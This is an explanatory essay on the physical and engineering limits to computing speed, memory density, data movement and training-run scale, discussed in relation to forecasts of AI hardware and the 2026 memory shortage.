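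### How fast anything can compute

To perform an operation, a computer has to change from one physical state to another that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the first. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that this change takes at least h/4E seconds, where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy. A system that alternates between two states can reach this limit, which is 4E/h changes per second. A system that passes through a long sequence of different states, as a useful computation does, can make at most half as many, or 2E/h. Each extra joule therefore adds at most about 3 × 10³³ operations per second.

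If all the mass of a 1.5-kilogram brain were available as energy for computing, the limit would be about 4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, which is 118 doublings above Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise the limit, because each one then gets less energy and runs proportionally more slowly.

*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) explains that small quantum computers already reach the limit, but only if E means the energy of the interactions that drive their operations. Nearly all their energy remains in the mass of their atoms and does no computing. Living things process information far more slowly than their energy would allow, except in photosynthesis, where some steps can run at the limit.

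Hans-Joachim Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. He combined the energy equivalent of mass with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and got mc²/h, or 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. The limit is useful for judging how long a secret key must be to withstand a search of every possible key, however much hardware improves. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at this limit and testing one key per operation, could try every 256-bit key in about two and a half minutes. Each added bit doubles the number of keys, so the same computer would need more than 10⁷¹ years to try every 512-bit key.

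Bremermann's figure is half the one that Margolus and Levitin's rate for long computations gives, but according to *Quantum speed limits* (2017), physicists have largely disputed his derivation. Lloyd says that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle, which relates the time a system needs to change to the spread of its possible energies. That spread can be very large even when the average energy is small, so the principle alone doesn't cap the speed of a machine with a given amount of energy. Margolus and Levitin addressed this problem by proving a limit based on average energy.

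Even their theorem may not be enough to cap computing speed. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described theoretical quantum systems that perform computational steps arbitrarily fast for their energy as the computation gets longer. He concluded that a firm cap needs further assumptions, such as limits on how densely matter can hold information and how fast information can travel. Physicists have good reasons to accept both limits, but the figure of 4 × 10⁵⁰ then depends on such assumptions as well as on energy.

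### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do if it ran at all these limits. Its energy would be 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Using the faster rate, for flipping between two states, he found that it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

He calculated its memory from the greatest entropy that a kilogram's worth of energy could have in a litre of space. To reach that entropy, the matter would have to turn entirely into radiation. The result is about 2 × 10³¹ bits, at a temperature of 590 million kelvins. Each bit can flip about 10¹⁹ times a second. The Bekenstein bound for a ball of the same mass and volume is nearly 10¹¹ times as high, so a valid bound can be far above what matter and radiation could actually achieve.

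Nobody could build this computer. No material could contain it, since in Lloyd's words its memory would look like "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang". Running it would also require controlling the exact state of every particle while keeping out all outside disturbance. Even then, the machine could get rid of wrong bits only by radiating them from its surface, so at full speed it could tolerate no more than about one error in ten billion operations. Radiating them would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. At that power the computer would use up the energy of its entire mass in under a nanosecond unless it were resupplied. Lloyd took this as a reason to run it more slowly.

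He also considered compressing the kilogram into a black hole. It could still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but it would hold only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, about 50 times Moravec's figure for a brain. It would evaporate into radiation in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Physicists don't yet have the theory of quantum gravity they would need to determine whether anyone could read an answer from that radiation.

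Lloyd's more useful calculation concerns ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atoms, and experimenters had already stored single bits on single atoms. If every atom stored one bit and flipped it 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second without exploding. But if each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the machine would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a million times the power that humanity uses. Almost all of its operations would therefore have to be reversible, meaning that they erase no information. Reading the memory would also be very slow, because at 10¹² bits per second, just a hundredth of it would take 3,000 years to read.

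How long memory can keep growing depends on which limit a forecaster chooses, as the next table shows. All three rows start from 100 terabytes.

| Limit | Bits | Doublings left | Years at 18 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bekenstein bound, 1.5 kg within 7 cm | 2.7 × 10⁴² | 91.4 | 137 |
| 1 kg turned into radiation in one litre | 2 × 10³¹ | 54.6 | 82 |
| 1 kg of ordinary matter, one bit per atom | 10²⁵ | 33.5 | 50 |

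### Building more machines instead

Even with a limit on each kilogram, people can store and process more information by using more mass. Dan Roberts, a physicist who works on AI, asked what would happen if someone kept adding servers to a heap. The heap's mass grows in proportion to the number of servers, N, but its radius grows only as the cube root of N. Any mass M becomes a black hole once it fits inside a radius of 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. That radius grows in proportion to N, so with enough servers it exceeds the heap's radius and the heap becomes a black hole, however light each server is.

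Roberts estimated that this would happen at roughly 10³⁷ servers. He gives an eight-chip server a mass of 130 kilograms and a volume of 0.15 cubic metres, which works out to about 2 × 10³⁶ servers, or 2 × 10³⁷ chips, so his figure is closer to the number of chips. The heap would weigh as much as 150 million Suns and, if centred on the Sun's position, would reach the asteroid belt. Its own weight would have crushed the servers long before it grew that large. The whole Earth would supply enough material for only about one fifty-trillionth of the chips.

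Roberts doesn't expect anyone to come close to the limit. He presents the black hole as proof that computation can't be unbounded and that the cycle of machines designing better machines must stop. But he asks whether any of the powers people attribute to future AI would be impossible with 10³⁶ chips and possible with 10³⁷. He sees no sign that the limit matters for the ones investors care about, such as answering questions and doing science. He thinks it probably matters only to people who imagine AI as an infinitely powerful god, not to those who think of it as a technology, even a transformative one. He also expects money to become a constraint much sooner. If a supercomputer costs $1 billion and each new generation costs ten times as much as the last, the fifth generation after it will cost as much as the world produces in a year.

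Spreading the machines out avoids the black hole, but the speed of light then limits growth to the cubic rate that Bostrom described. Between the hundredth and thousandth years of a civilisation's expansion, the volume within its reach grows at most a thousandfold. Computing power that doubled every 18 months would grow that much in 15 years. Bostrom thought that only new physics could let exponential growth continue indefinitely.

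### More bits than atoms

In *The information catastrophe*, the physicist Melvin Vopson (2020) used similar reasoning to estimate when the total number of bits people have produced would reach 10⁵⁰, roughly the number of atoms on Earth. He started from an IBM estimate that people produce 2.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes a day, or 7.3 × 10²¹ bits a year. If annual production grows by 20% a year, the total reaches 10⁵⁰ after about 340 years. At 50% growth it takes about 150 years, and at 1% about 6,000.

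Energy would run out sooner. Writing all of today's data at Landauer's limit would take less than a millionth of a watt, but if the amount of data grew by 20% a year, the power needed would reach 18.5 × 10¹² watts, the world's total consumption, after about 246 years. The 246-year figure comes from Vopson's preprint. The published version gives 285 years because it overstates the world's consumption a thousandfold. Vopson also calculated when the data would make up half the Earth's mass, but that calculation relies on his own unconfirmed conjecture that stored bits have mass.

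Vopson's total counts all the data people have produced, but the number of atoms limits only how much they can store. People often delete old data, and much of what they produce never reaches permanent storage. Vopson acknowledged the deletions and allowed that growth might level off as the population stops growing and people everywhere get access to computers. There is no reason to expect a catastrophe, because storage or electricity would become expensive as it became scarce, and people would keep less.

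Ćirković (2022), in *The Information Catastrophe and Space Settlement*, replied that people could settle space, where they would have more material and could run their computers at lower temperatures. But at 20% annual growth, a thousand times as much material would delay the date by only 38 years. Cooling computers from 300 kelvins to 3 would cut Landauer's limit a hundredfold, which would delay the energy shortage by 25 years. Vopson's calculation is a poor forecast, but it shows why almost any way around a physical limit delays it only briefly while growth stays exponential.

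### Whether growth ends, and when

The case that exponential growth in computing must end is very strong. It depends on a limit to how much computing a region can hold and a limit to how fast people can reach new regions. Under these limits, total computing can eventually grow no faster than the cube of time. The exact limits hardly matter, because an exponential eventually overtakes any cubic curve. If the estimated limit on density were a trillion times too low, correcting it would add only about 40 doublings. Kurzweil's claim of practically unlimited resources therefore can't be true of bits and operations unless physicists are wrong about something fundamental. For the same reason, no real computer will reach the infinite speed that Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations produce.

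The limits are much weaker evidence about timing. A bound rules out machines above it, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one just below it. Lloyd thought it highly unlikely that Moore's law would continue for the roughly 250 years needed to reach his one-kilogram computer. Growth could end far below the physical limits if engineers run out of workable designs or buyers run out of money. Chalmers says that physics leaves plenty of room above the human level, and these limits support him only in the sense that no known law forbids machines above that level.

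The limits also apply to bits and operations, and only indirectly to ability. Better training methods have recently made each operation about three times as effective every year, and the Bekenstein and Landauer limits don't determine how long that can continue. Machines could keep getting more capable for some time after their hardware stops improving.

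## How densely memory devices can store information

Moravec and Bostrom expected memory to keep pace with processing speed, but it has fallen far behind, partly because engineers can no longer shrink most kinds of memory cell much further. The physical reason is different for each kind. Matter can store data far more densely, as DNA does, but nobody can yet read or write such dense storage quickly.

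### A byte for every operation per second

The old ratio of one byte of memory for each operation per second had held for fifty years. By Moravec's account, the earliest electronic computers had a few thousand bytes and did a few thousand calculations per second, and the largest supercomputers of 1998 had a trillion bytes and did a trillion calculations per second. At this ratio, a computer needs roughly one second to run once through its memory.

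Moravec illustrated the ratio of memory to speed with Apple's early Macintoshes, which all ran at half a MIPS. The first had an eighth of a megabyte and seemed very fast but could run only small programs. The last had four megabytes and ran large programs so slowly that Apple soon replaced it. He thought customers kept the ratio steady by asking whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or on memory.

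Nvidia's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* from Tom's Hardware. The next table shows the chip's speed divided by that capacity.

| Precision | Operations per second | Operations per second for each byte |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 115 |
| 32-bit | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 450 |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 14,000 |
| 4-bit (training) | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 120,000 |

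The premise is therefore wrong by two to five orders of magnitude, and by four at the precision that suits AI models. Each chip would need 4 petabytes of memory to restore the ratio at 16 bits.

Moravec noted exceptions, such as processors for sound and video, which have many MIPS for each megabyte. Rubin descends from chips that Nvidia designed to render video game graphics. A neural network also uses each stored number many times, so buyers have had good reason to spend additional money on faster arithmetic rather than more memory.

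Bostrom had a second reason to ignore memory. He assumed a high firing rate, so a machine imitating the brain with one byte per synapse would run short of processing speed before memory. Carlsmith's figures allow at most 100 FLOP/s per synapse. If a machine does need a byte for every synapse, it then needs at least one byte for every 100 FLOP/s, which is about 140 times the ratio of memory to speed in a Rubin chip, and memory is the bottleneck. Holding 100 terabytes takes 347 Rubin chips, which together perform 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at 16 bits, or 1,400 times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for the brain's tasks.

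### Why memory cells have nearly stopped shrinking

DRAM is the main memory of almost every computer. Each cell has one transistor and one capacitor, which stores a 1 as a small electric charge. To read the cell, the chip connects the capacitor to a long wire and detects a slight change in the wire's voltage. With too little charge, the change would be too small to distinguish from electrical noise, so the capacitor has to hold tens of thousands of electrons, however small the rest of the cell becomes.

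Engineers have maintained the charge by making the capacitor taller. It is now a pillar about a micrometre high and a few tens of nanometres wide, and a much taller or thinner one would be very hard to etch and might fall against its neighbours. A thinner insulating layer would also increase capacitance, but it would leak charge. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2024 that DRAM density had only doubled in the previous decade, whereas at its fastest it had grown a hundredfold per decade. Manufacturers hope to increase density further by stacking layers of cells within a chip.

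High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies Rubin's 288 gigabytes, consists of stacks of finished DRAM chips. Stacking puts more memory next to the processor, but it doesn't lower the cost per bit, because each layer requires manufacturing another chip.

SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself, stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. Four of them hold one another in one of two states, so the cell needs no capacitor. Tiny transistors vary by chance, because a difference of a few atoms can change the voltage at which they switch. In a chip with hundreds of millions of cells, some will be so mismatched that reading them flips the stored bit. The densest cells already use the smallest transistors the factory can make, so designers can't save space by choosing smaller ones. TSMC's cell occupied 0.021 square micrometres in its 5-nanometre process of 2020 and the same area in a 3-nanometre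 process three years later, although its logic circuits became about 1.6 times as dense. The next process improved SRAM density by roughly a tenth.

Flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, traps electrons in an insulated layer. By the early 2010s, the smallest flat cells held only around a hundred electrons, and losing about ten could change the stored value. To avoid this problem, manufacturers went back to larger cells and stacked them in layers. Samsung's first such chip, in 2013, had 24 layers and stored about 1 gigabit per square millimetre. A design it presented in 2025 had more than 400 layers and stored 28 gigabits per square millimetre, so density had doubled every two and a half years on average.

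Stacking more layers is difficult because the factory must etch narrow holes through the entire stack, and the current that reads a cell weakens as it passes through more layers. Storing more bits in each cell brings diminishing returns. Going from four bits to five adds 25% to the capacity, but the chip has to distinguish 32 levels of charge instead of 16.

A hard disk stores each bit in a group of magnetic grains. Heat can flip a grain at random, and the average time before it does is about

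10⁻⁹ × e^(KV/kT) seconds,

where K is the energy per unit volume that holds the magnetisation in place, V is the grain's volume and kT is the thermal energy. If KV is 60 times kT, the grain lasts 3.6 billion years. Halve its volume and it lasts three hours. A material with a higher K would allow smaller grains, but ordinary recording heads can't produce a strong enough field to write on it. Seagate's newest drives get round this by heating each spot with a laser while they write. Even so, disk density has risen by less than 10% a year on average since about 2010, compared with 60% or more in the 1990s.

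The densest of the four devices stores about 700 times as much information per unit area as the least dense. The next table shows the area each would need to store 100 terabytes, Moravec's figure for the brain's memory. All the values in the table are approximate.

| Device | Bits per square millimetre | Recent growth | Area for 100 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 38 million | a tenth in the latest process | 21 m² |
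| DRAM | 400 million | 7% a year | 2 m² |
| Hard disk | 3 billion | under 10% a year | 0.3 m² |
| Flash | 28 billion | 30% a year | 0.03 m² |

Memory engineers have responded to past obstacles by changing the design, as they did with flash. But the most successful change, stacking, requires more material and manufacturing steps to increase capacity. Shrinking cells gave engineers more bits from the same material and nearly the same work, which is why memory used to get cheaper so quickly.

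### DNA and single atoms

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, or bases, so each base can carry two bits. Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski (2017) encoded 2.1 megabytes in DNA and recovered them without error, using a method that could store 215 petabytes per gram. At that density, the DNA needed to store 100 terabytes would weigh about half a milligram.

The difficulty is getting data in and out of DNA. In 2019 researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington built a fully automatic system that wrote the five-byte word "hello" in DNA and read it back in 21 hours. Larger machines make many strands in parallel, but each strand still grows one base at a time. Erlich and Zielinski paid $7,000 for their DNA, and at that price 100 terabytes would cost over $300 billion. Reading is easier. The fastest commercial sequencing machines read up to 16 trillion bases in about two days,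 so one machine could read 100 terabytes in 50 days if it read each base only once, but in practice it reads each several times to correct errors.

Floris Kalff and colleagues (2016) came close to the limit of one bit per atom. They stored a kilobyte by moving individual chlorine atoms on a copper surface, at a density of about 800 billion bits per square millimetre. This is only about 28 times the density of Samsung's flash chip, which has hundreds of layers instead of one. The surface had to stay at 77 kelvins. Writing each eight-byte block took about ten minutes, so one such device would need over 200 million years to write 100 terabytes.

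These experiments show that the limits on DRAM and disks come from their designs, and even the experimental densities are far below the Bekenstein bound. But a computer running an AI model has to read the model's stored numbers many times each second, and neither DNA storage nor an atom-moving microscope is nearly fast enough.

### The brain's 100 terabytes in chips

An HBM4 stack holds 36 gigabytes in about a tenth of a cubic centimetre, so 100 terabytes takes 2,800 stacks with a total volume of about 280 cubic centimetres. The memory chips alone would take up about a fifth of the brain's volume, which Moravec gave as 1,500 cubic centimetres.

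Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists 20.7 terabytes of HBM4 for a rack of 72 Rubin chips, so 100 terabytes, with the machines around it, fills nearly five racks. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre supports 40,000 of the chips, or 2.5 kilowatts for each. The 347 chips that hold 100 terabytes would need about 870 kilowatts. Nearly all of that would go to arithmetic, moving data and cooling, while refreshing the charge in that much DRAM would take a few kilowatts.

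Flash takes much less space and power. Solidigm sells a 122-terabyte drive that takes up about 105 cubic centimetres and uses up to about 25 watts, close to the brain's 20. But reading its entire contents once would take hours, compared with 13 milliseconds for the Rubin chips working together.

TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) cites figures from the market research firm Counterpoint that show the price of HBM4 heading toward $4 per gigabit. It also reports a price of $30.61 for a standard 128-gigabit flash chip.

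| 100 terabytes in | Volume | Power | Price in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brain | 1,500 cm³ | 20 W | |
| HBM4, chips only | 280 cm³ | a few kW to refresh | $3.2 million |
| HBM4, in working racks | about 7 m³ | 870 kW | much more than $3.2 million |
| Flash, in one drive | 105 cm³ | up to 25 W | about $190,000 |

The flash price is probably too high, because the chip stores two bits per cell while large drives store four. The HBM price is also uncertain. GamesBeat (2026) reported that HBM prices had fallen over the year to the second quarter while ordinary DRAM prices surged, and that analysts expected HBM prices to rise too in 2027.

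Moravec expected a complete machine with 100 terabytes of memory to cost $1,000 in the 2020s. At the average DRAM price of $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, $1,000 bought 66 gigabytes. Before the shortage, DRAM cost 20 to 30 cents per gigabit, so $1,000 would have bought at most 625 gigabytes.

### The memory shortage of 2026

DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the number of bits shipped rose only about 4%, TechRadar reported. Almost all of the revenue increase came from higher prices. AI companies bought so much DRAM that smartphone and PC shipments fell by about 20%. Manufacturers make HBM and ordinary DRAM on the same production lines, so making more HBM leaves less capacity for everything else (S&P Global, 2026). According to Micron, a bit of HBM takes about three times as much silicon as a bit of ordinary DRAM.

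Kwak Noh-Jung, the chief executive of SK Hynix, expects the memory shortage to last through the end of 2030, according to CNA's *SK Hynix to start AI chip output in Indiana in 2029* (2026). His company is the largest maker of HBM. Ganglani reported in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026) that by October the company had signed long-term agreements for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028.

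Chey Tae-won, who chairs the group that controls SK Hynix, blamed the memory shortage on "a lack of wafer capacity", according to TweakTown's *Sound the alarm, DRAM shortage and memory crisis could last until 2030* (2026). Wafers are the silicon discs on which factories make chips. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026) reports that he put wafer supply more than 20% below demand and said adding more takes at least four to five years. Manufacturers know how to make more memory but lack the factories, and new plants in Idaho, South Korea and Japan are due to start production in 2027 and 2028.

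Physical limits still make the shortage harder to end. If supply is 20% below demand, manufacturers need to produce 25% more bits. When DRAM density grew a hundredfold per decade, they could have done that with denser chips from the same number of wafers in about six months, if demand had stayed constant. At one doubling per decade, the same increase takes more than three years, so manufacturers have to build factories instead.

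Memory companies profit from forecasts of lasting scarcity, which may make customers sign contracts sooner. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, whom TechRadar cites, pointed out that earlier memory booms all ended when new supply arrived, and he expects new supply in late 2027 or 2028. Investors also had doubts. Ganglani noted that SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, despite record revenue. But more customers than before have committed to buying for several years, so prices may fall more slowly than in past cycles.

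If memory prices stay high, they could also slow the growth of processing power. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending grew by half. On those figures, the amount left for processors, buildings and everything else would fall by about 9%.

### Whether capable models need that many bytes

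Memory density matters less if a machine can match people without a byte for every synapse. Byrnes first estimated 10 gigabytes, which is what a person would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years. He said in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that this rate might be too high. His later estimate was 100 gigabytes, and that much HBM4 would cost $3,200 at $4 per gigabit, a thousandth of the price of 100 terabytes.

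The sizes of open models, whose stored numbers anyone can download, give his view some support. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from 2025, takes up about 60 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion numbers of one byte each, or 671 gigabytes. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion numbers, which take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. Kimi K2 fits in the memory of two Rubin chips and is 1/200 the size of Moravec's estimate for the brain, yet these models store more facts than any person remembers.

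Running a model takes more memory than storing it, however, because the computer also keeps intermediate results for all the text processed so far. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, these take about half a megabyte for each word or part of a word, or 66 gigabytes for the longest permitted text. A company serving a hundred users with texts of that length at once would need 6.6 terabytes for these results and only 0.8 terabytes for the model. Training also takes more memory. A common method keeps about 16 bytes for each of the model's numbers, so a model with a trillion numbers would need 16 terabytes, which is still less than one rack of Rubin chips holds.

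None of these models can do everything a person can, so their sizes show only that a great deal of knowledge fits into a few hundred gigabytes. Byrnes thinks they mainly lack the ability to figure out how to do unfamiliar things, and he doesn't expect that ability to take much more storage. However, he says one of the most likely ways his overall conclusion could fail is that his memory estimate is badly wrong and human-level AI needs 10 to 100 terabytes.

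Even then, the machine might not need all of it in fast memory. Byrnes notes that people sometimes can't remember something until a friend gives them a hint, which suggests that most of what a brain stores is dormant at any moment. A machine that worked the same way could keep its dormant knowledge in flash, at about a seventeenth of the price of HBM4, and load only what it needed. Kimi K2 already uses only about 3% of its numbers for each word or part of a word, but it uses a different 3% each time, so people who want quick answers generally keep the whole model in fast memory.

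## What it costs to move information

A processor can calculate only with numbers that have reached it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, most models use all their stored numbers, and the processor has to fetch them from memory again because they don't fit on the processor itself. It does the arithmetic on each number almost instantly and then waits for more, so a chip with a full memory and very fast circuits can still be idle nearly all the time.

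### Operations per byte

Programmers predict this waiting from a program's arithmetic intensity, which Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, define as the number of operations it performs per byte fetched from memory. On a chip with processing power P and bandwidth B, a program with arithmetic intensity I can run at no more than

min(P, B × I) operations per second.

If I is below P/B, bandwidth sets the pace. If it is above P/B, arithmetic does.

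Meta's Llama 3 70B is a model with 70 billion stored numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 140 gigabytes, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). A Rubin chip can fetch 22 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, so one chip takes 6.4 milliseconds to read the model once. Each number requires one multiplication and one addition, or 140 billion operations in total, which take the chip only 0.035 milliseconds at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The arithmetic intensity is 1 operation per byte, while P/B is about 182, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

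The usual remedy is batching. Once the chip has fetched a number, it can use it for many people's requests before fetching the next.

| Requests at once | Fetching the model | Arithmetic | Tokens per second for each request | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 ms | 0.035 ms | 157 | 157 |
| 10 | 6.4 ms | 0.35 ms | 157 | 1,570 |
| 182 | 6.4 ms | 6.4 ms | 157 | 28,600 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 ms | 35 ms | 29 | 28,600 |

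The company running the model can serve extra users without slowing anyone down, up to 182 requests. Beyond that, the total stops rising and each user waits longer.

Real systems do worse than the table because each request also has its own cache of intermediate results, which the chip must read again for every token and cannot share among users. By Patel and Singh's figures, this model's cache takes 1.3 gigabytes for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes for one of 128,000. The chip has 148 gigabytes to spare, enough for the caches of three 128,000-token texts. Once a text passes about 2,300 tokens, reading its cache takes longer than the 0.035 milliseconds of arithmetic it needs, so adding more such requests cannot keep the arithmetic circuits fully used.

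Designers have responded by changing the models. Patel and Singh describe a series of designs that shrink the cache. The latest, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cuts it roughly tenfold from the original design. Storing the model's own numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 could also raise the speed of a single request on the same chip to about 630 tokens per second.

A language model reads a prompt much more efficiently than it writes an answer, because it can process all the prompt's tokens at once. Gholami and colleagues measured a similar difference between two models that are about the same size and need about the same number of operations. On an Intel processor, GPT-2, which writes one token at a time, took far longer than BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once.

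### The energy of fetching a number

Moving data also takes more energy than calculating with it. Engineers still quote the energy figures that Mark Horowitz of Stanford published in 2014 for chips with 45-nanometre features. The next table compares them with newer ones, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

| | Horowitz, 2014 | Newer equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 32-bit numbers | 3.7 | 1.3 |
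| Fetch 64 bits from a megabyte of on-chip memory | 100 | 14 |
| Fetch 64 bits from off-chip memory | 1,300 to 2,600 | about 200 |
| Send 64 bits to another machine | | about 2,400 |

The newer figures for multiplication and on-chip memory come from Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google (2021) and apply to 7-nanometre chips. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists a stack of HBM4 memory with a bandwidth of 1,638 gigabytes per second and a power of 40 watts, which gives the off-chip figure of 3 picojoules per bit. The last row uses a 2025 statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that an optical transceiver carrying 1.6 terabits per second uses about 30 watts. A message needs a transceiver at each end, and the switches in between use additional power.

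The energy needed to fetch data from off-chip memory has fallen faster than the energy needed for multiplication, largely because HBM sits millimetres from the processor instead of centimetres. Fetching 64 bits used to take at least 350 times the energy of a multiplication and now takes about 150 times. In the Llama example, a single request uses 3.4 joules per token to fetch the model. The arithmetic uses less than 0.09 joules per token, even if all the electricity of the 100-megawatt Rubin data centre that NVIDIA describes is counted as arithmetic. When 182 requests share each fetch, fetching the model takes 0.02 joules per token.

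These costs come from today's wires and circuits, not from Landauer's limit, which is about a billion times lower than three picojoules per bit.

### Whether the gap is still growing

John Ousterhout warned in 1990 that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processors, and in 1995 William Wulf and Sally McKee named the problem the memory wall. They imagined a processor that finds 80% of its data in fast on-chip memory and fetches the other 20% from main memory. Once a fetch takes more than five clock cycles, main memory alone determines the program's speed.

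Gholami and colleagues found that the gap between processing power and the speed of moving data had grown by 2024. Over 20 years, the peak processing power of server chips rose 60,000-fold, while memory bandwidth rose 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips rose 30-fold. Ma and Patterson found a smaller difference for Nvidia's chips between 2012 and 2022, when speed on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold and bandwidth rose 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep widening.

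The newest chips complicate that forecast. The next table compares the H100 of 2022 with Rubin, using bandwidths from Wccftech for the newer chip.

| | Growth per two years, long run | H100 | Rubin | Growth per two years since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 3.0 | 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.0 |
| 8-bit operations per second | | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 3.0 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.6 | 3.35 | 22 | 2.6 |
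| Links between nearby chips (TB/s) | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

Gholami and colleagues give a single long-run growth rate for peak processing power at all precisions, but recent trends differ by precision. At 16 bits, memory bandwidth has grown faster than arithmetic since 2022, and the number of operations a program must do per byte to keep the chip busy has fallen from about 300 to 182. At 8 bits, that number has risen from 600 to 800. The memory wall is therefore still growing only for programs that use shorter numbers, which also have fewer bytes to move. Most of the recent gain in bandwidth came in a single generation. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) lists Rubin's bandwidth as 2.74 times that of the chip it replaces.

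According to Ma and Patterson, the price per unit of bandwidth rose 35% for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) between 2023 and 2025, but fell by more than half for ordinary memory between 2022 and 2025. HBM is expensive partly because the connections to memory run along a processor's edges. Doubling the length of each side gives a chip four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge for connections. Engineers can avoid this limit by stacking memory directly on the processor and connecting them vertically. Ma and Patterson estimate that putting the arithmetic in the bottom layer of an HBM stack would cut the power needed for the same bandwidth by a factor of two or three. However, a stack is harder to cool because it has less surface from which to lose heat.

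Another approach is to keep everything in on-chip memory. Cerebras and Groq designed chips that way about a decade ago, but language models soon grew too large to fit, and both companies had to add external memory.

### Distance and delay

Greater bandwidth doesn't make the first byte arrive any sooner. Light covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and about 20 in optical fibre. It travels 19 centimetres in one clock cycle of LineShine's processors, so a processor can't get an answer within a cycle from anything more than about 10 centimetres away. Signals on a chip are slower still. A wire's resistance and capacitance increase with its length, so its delay increases with the square of the length unless engineers add amplifiers along the way, which use energy.

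Signals therefore take longer to cross larger machines. If engineers pack chips as closely as possible in three dimensions, a machine with eight times as many chips is twice as wide, and a signal takes twice as long to cross it. If the chips are spread across the floor of a data centre, having four times as many doubles the distance.

Bandwidth falls with distance too. By NVIDIA's figures, a Rubin chip gets 22 terabytes per second from its own memory, 3.6 over its links to the other chips in its rack, and 0.2 (1.6 terabits per second) over the network to other racks.

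The speed of light accounts for only a small part of today's delays. Even over a fast network, a message between two machines takes about a microsecond. If the machines are 20 metres apart, light takes a tenth of that time to travel through the fibre, and switches and other electronics account for the rest. Engineers could probably remove much of the electronic delay, but the time light takes to cross the building would then be a significant part of what remained.

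Many of the brain's long fibres carry signals at around 10 metres per second, so a signal takes about 15 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres. Light in an optical fibre covers 3,000 kilometres in that time, so a machine as wide as a continent could have internal delays no longer than a brain's. To think the same way a thousand times as fast, the machine would have to fit within 3 kilometres, and at a million times as fast, within 3 metres. A mind of the kind Vinge called weakly superhuman, which is only faster than a person's, could therefore be very fast or very large, but not both.

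### How large a training run can get

Training makes better use of a chip than generating text does, because it processes millions of tokens together. But a developer has to divide a large run among many chips, and the smaller each chip's share, the lower its arithmetic intensity (the amount of arithmetic it does for each number it moves). To multiply two n × n tables of numbers, a chip does n³ multiplications but moves only 3n² numbers. According to *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), an H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs tables of about 900 × 900 before the arithmetic takes as long as moving the numbers.

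Some of the work can't be divided. A training program adjusts the model's stored numbers after each batch of examples, and the next batch has to start from the adjusted numbers. Within a batch, each layer of the model needs the previous layer's results. Developers can use larger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra examples hardly improve the adjustment.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the effect on a three-month H100 training run for a model with about 100 layers, using batches of 4 million tokens. The chips start to lose efficiency at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 40 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. Past that point, a developer can still train faster by buying more chips, but doubling them raises the total speed by only 60% or 70%.

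Delay then imposes a firmer limit. Each layer involves four multiplications of tables, one after another, and each takes at least 9 microseconds, including the communication between chips. One batch therefore takes at least

4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds.

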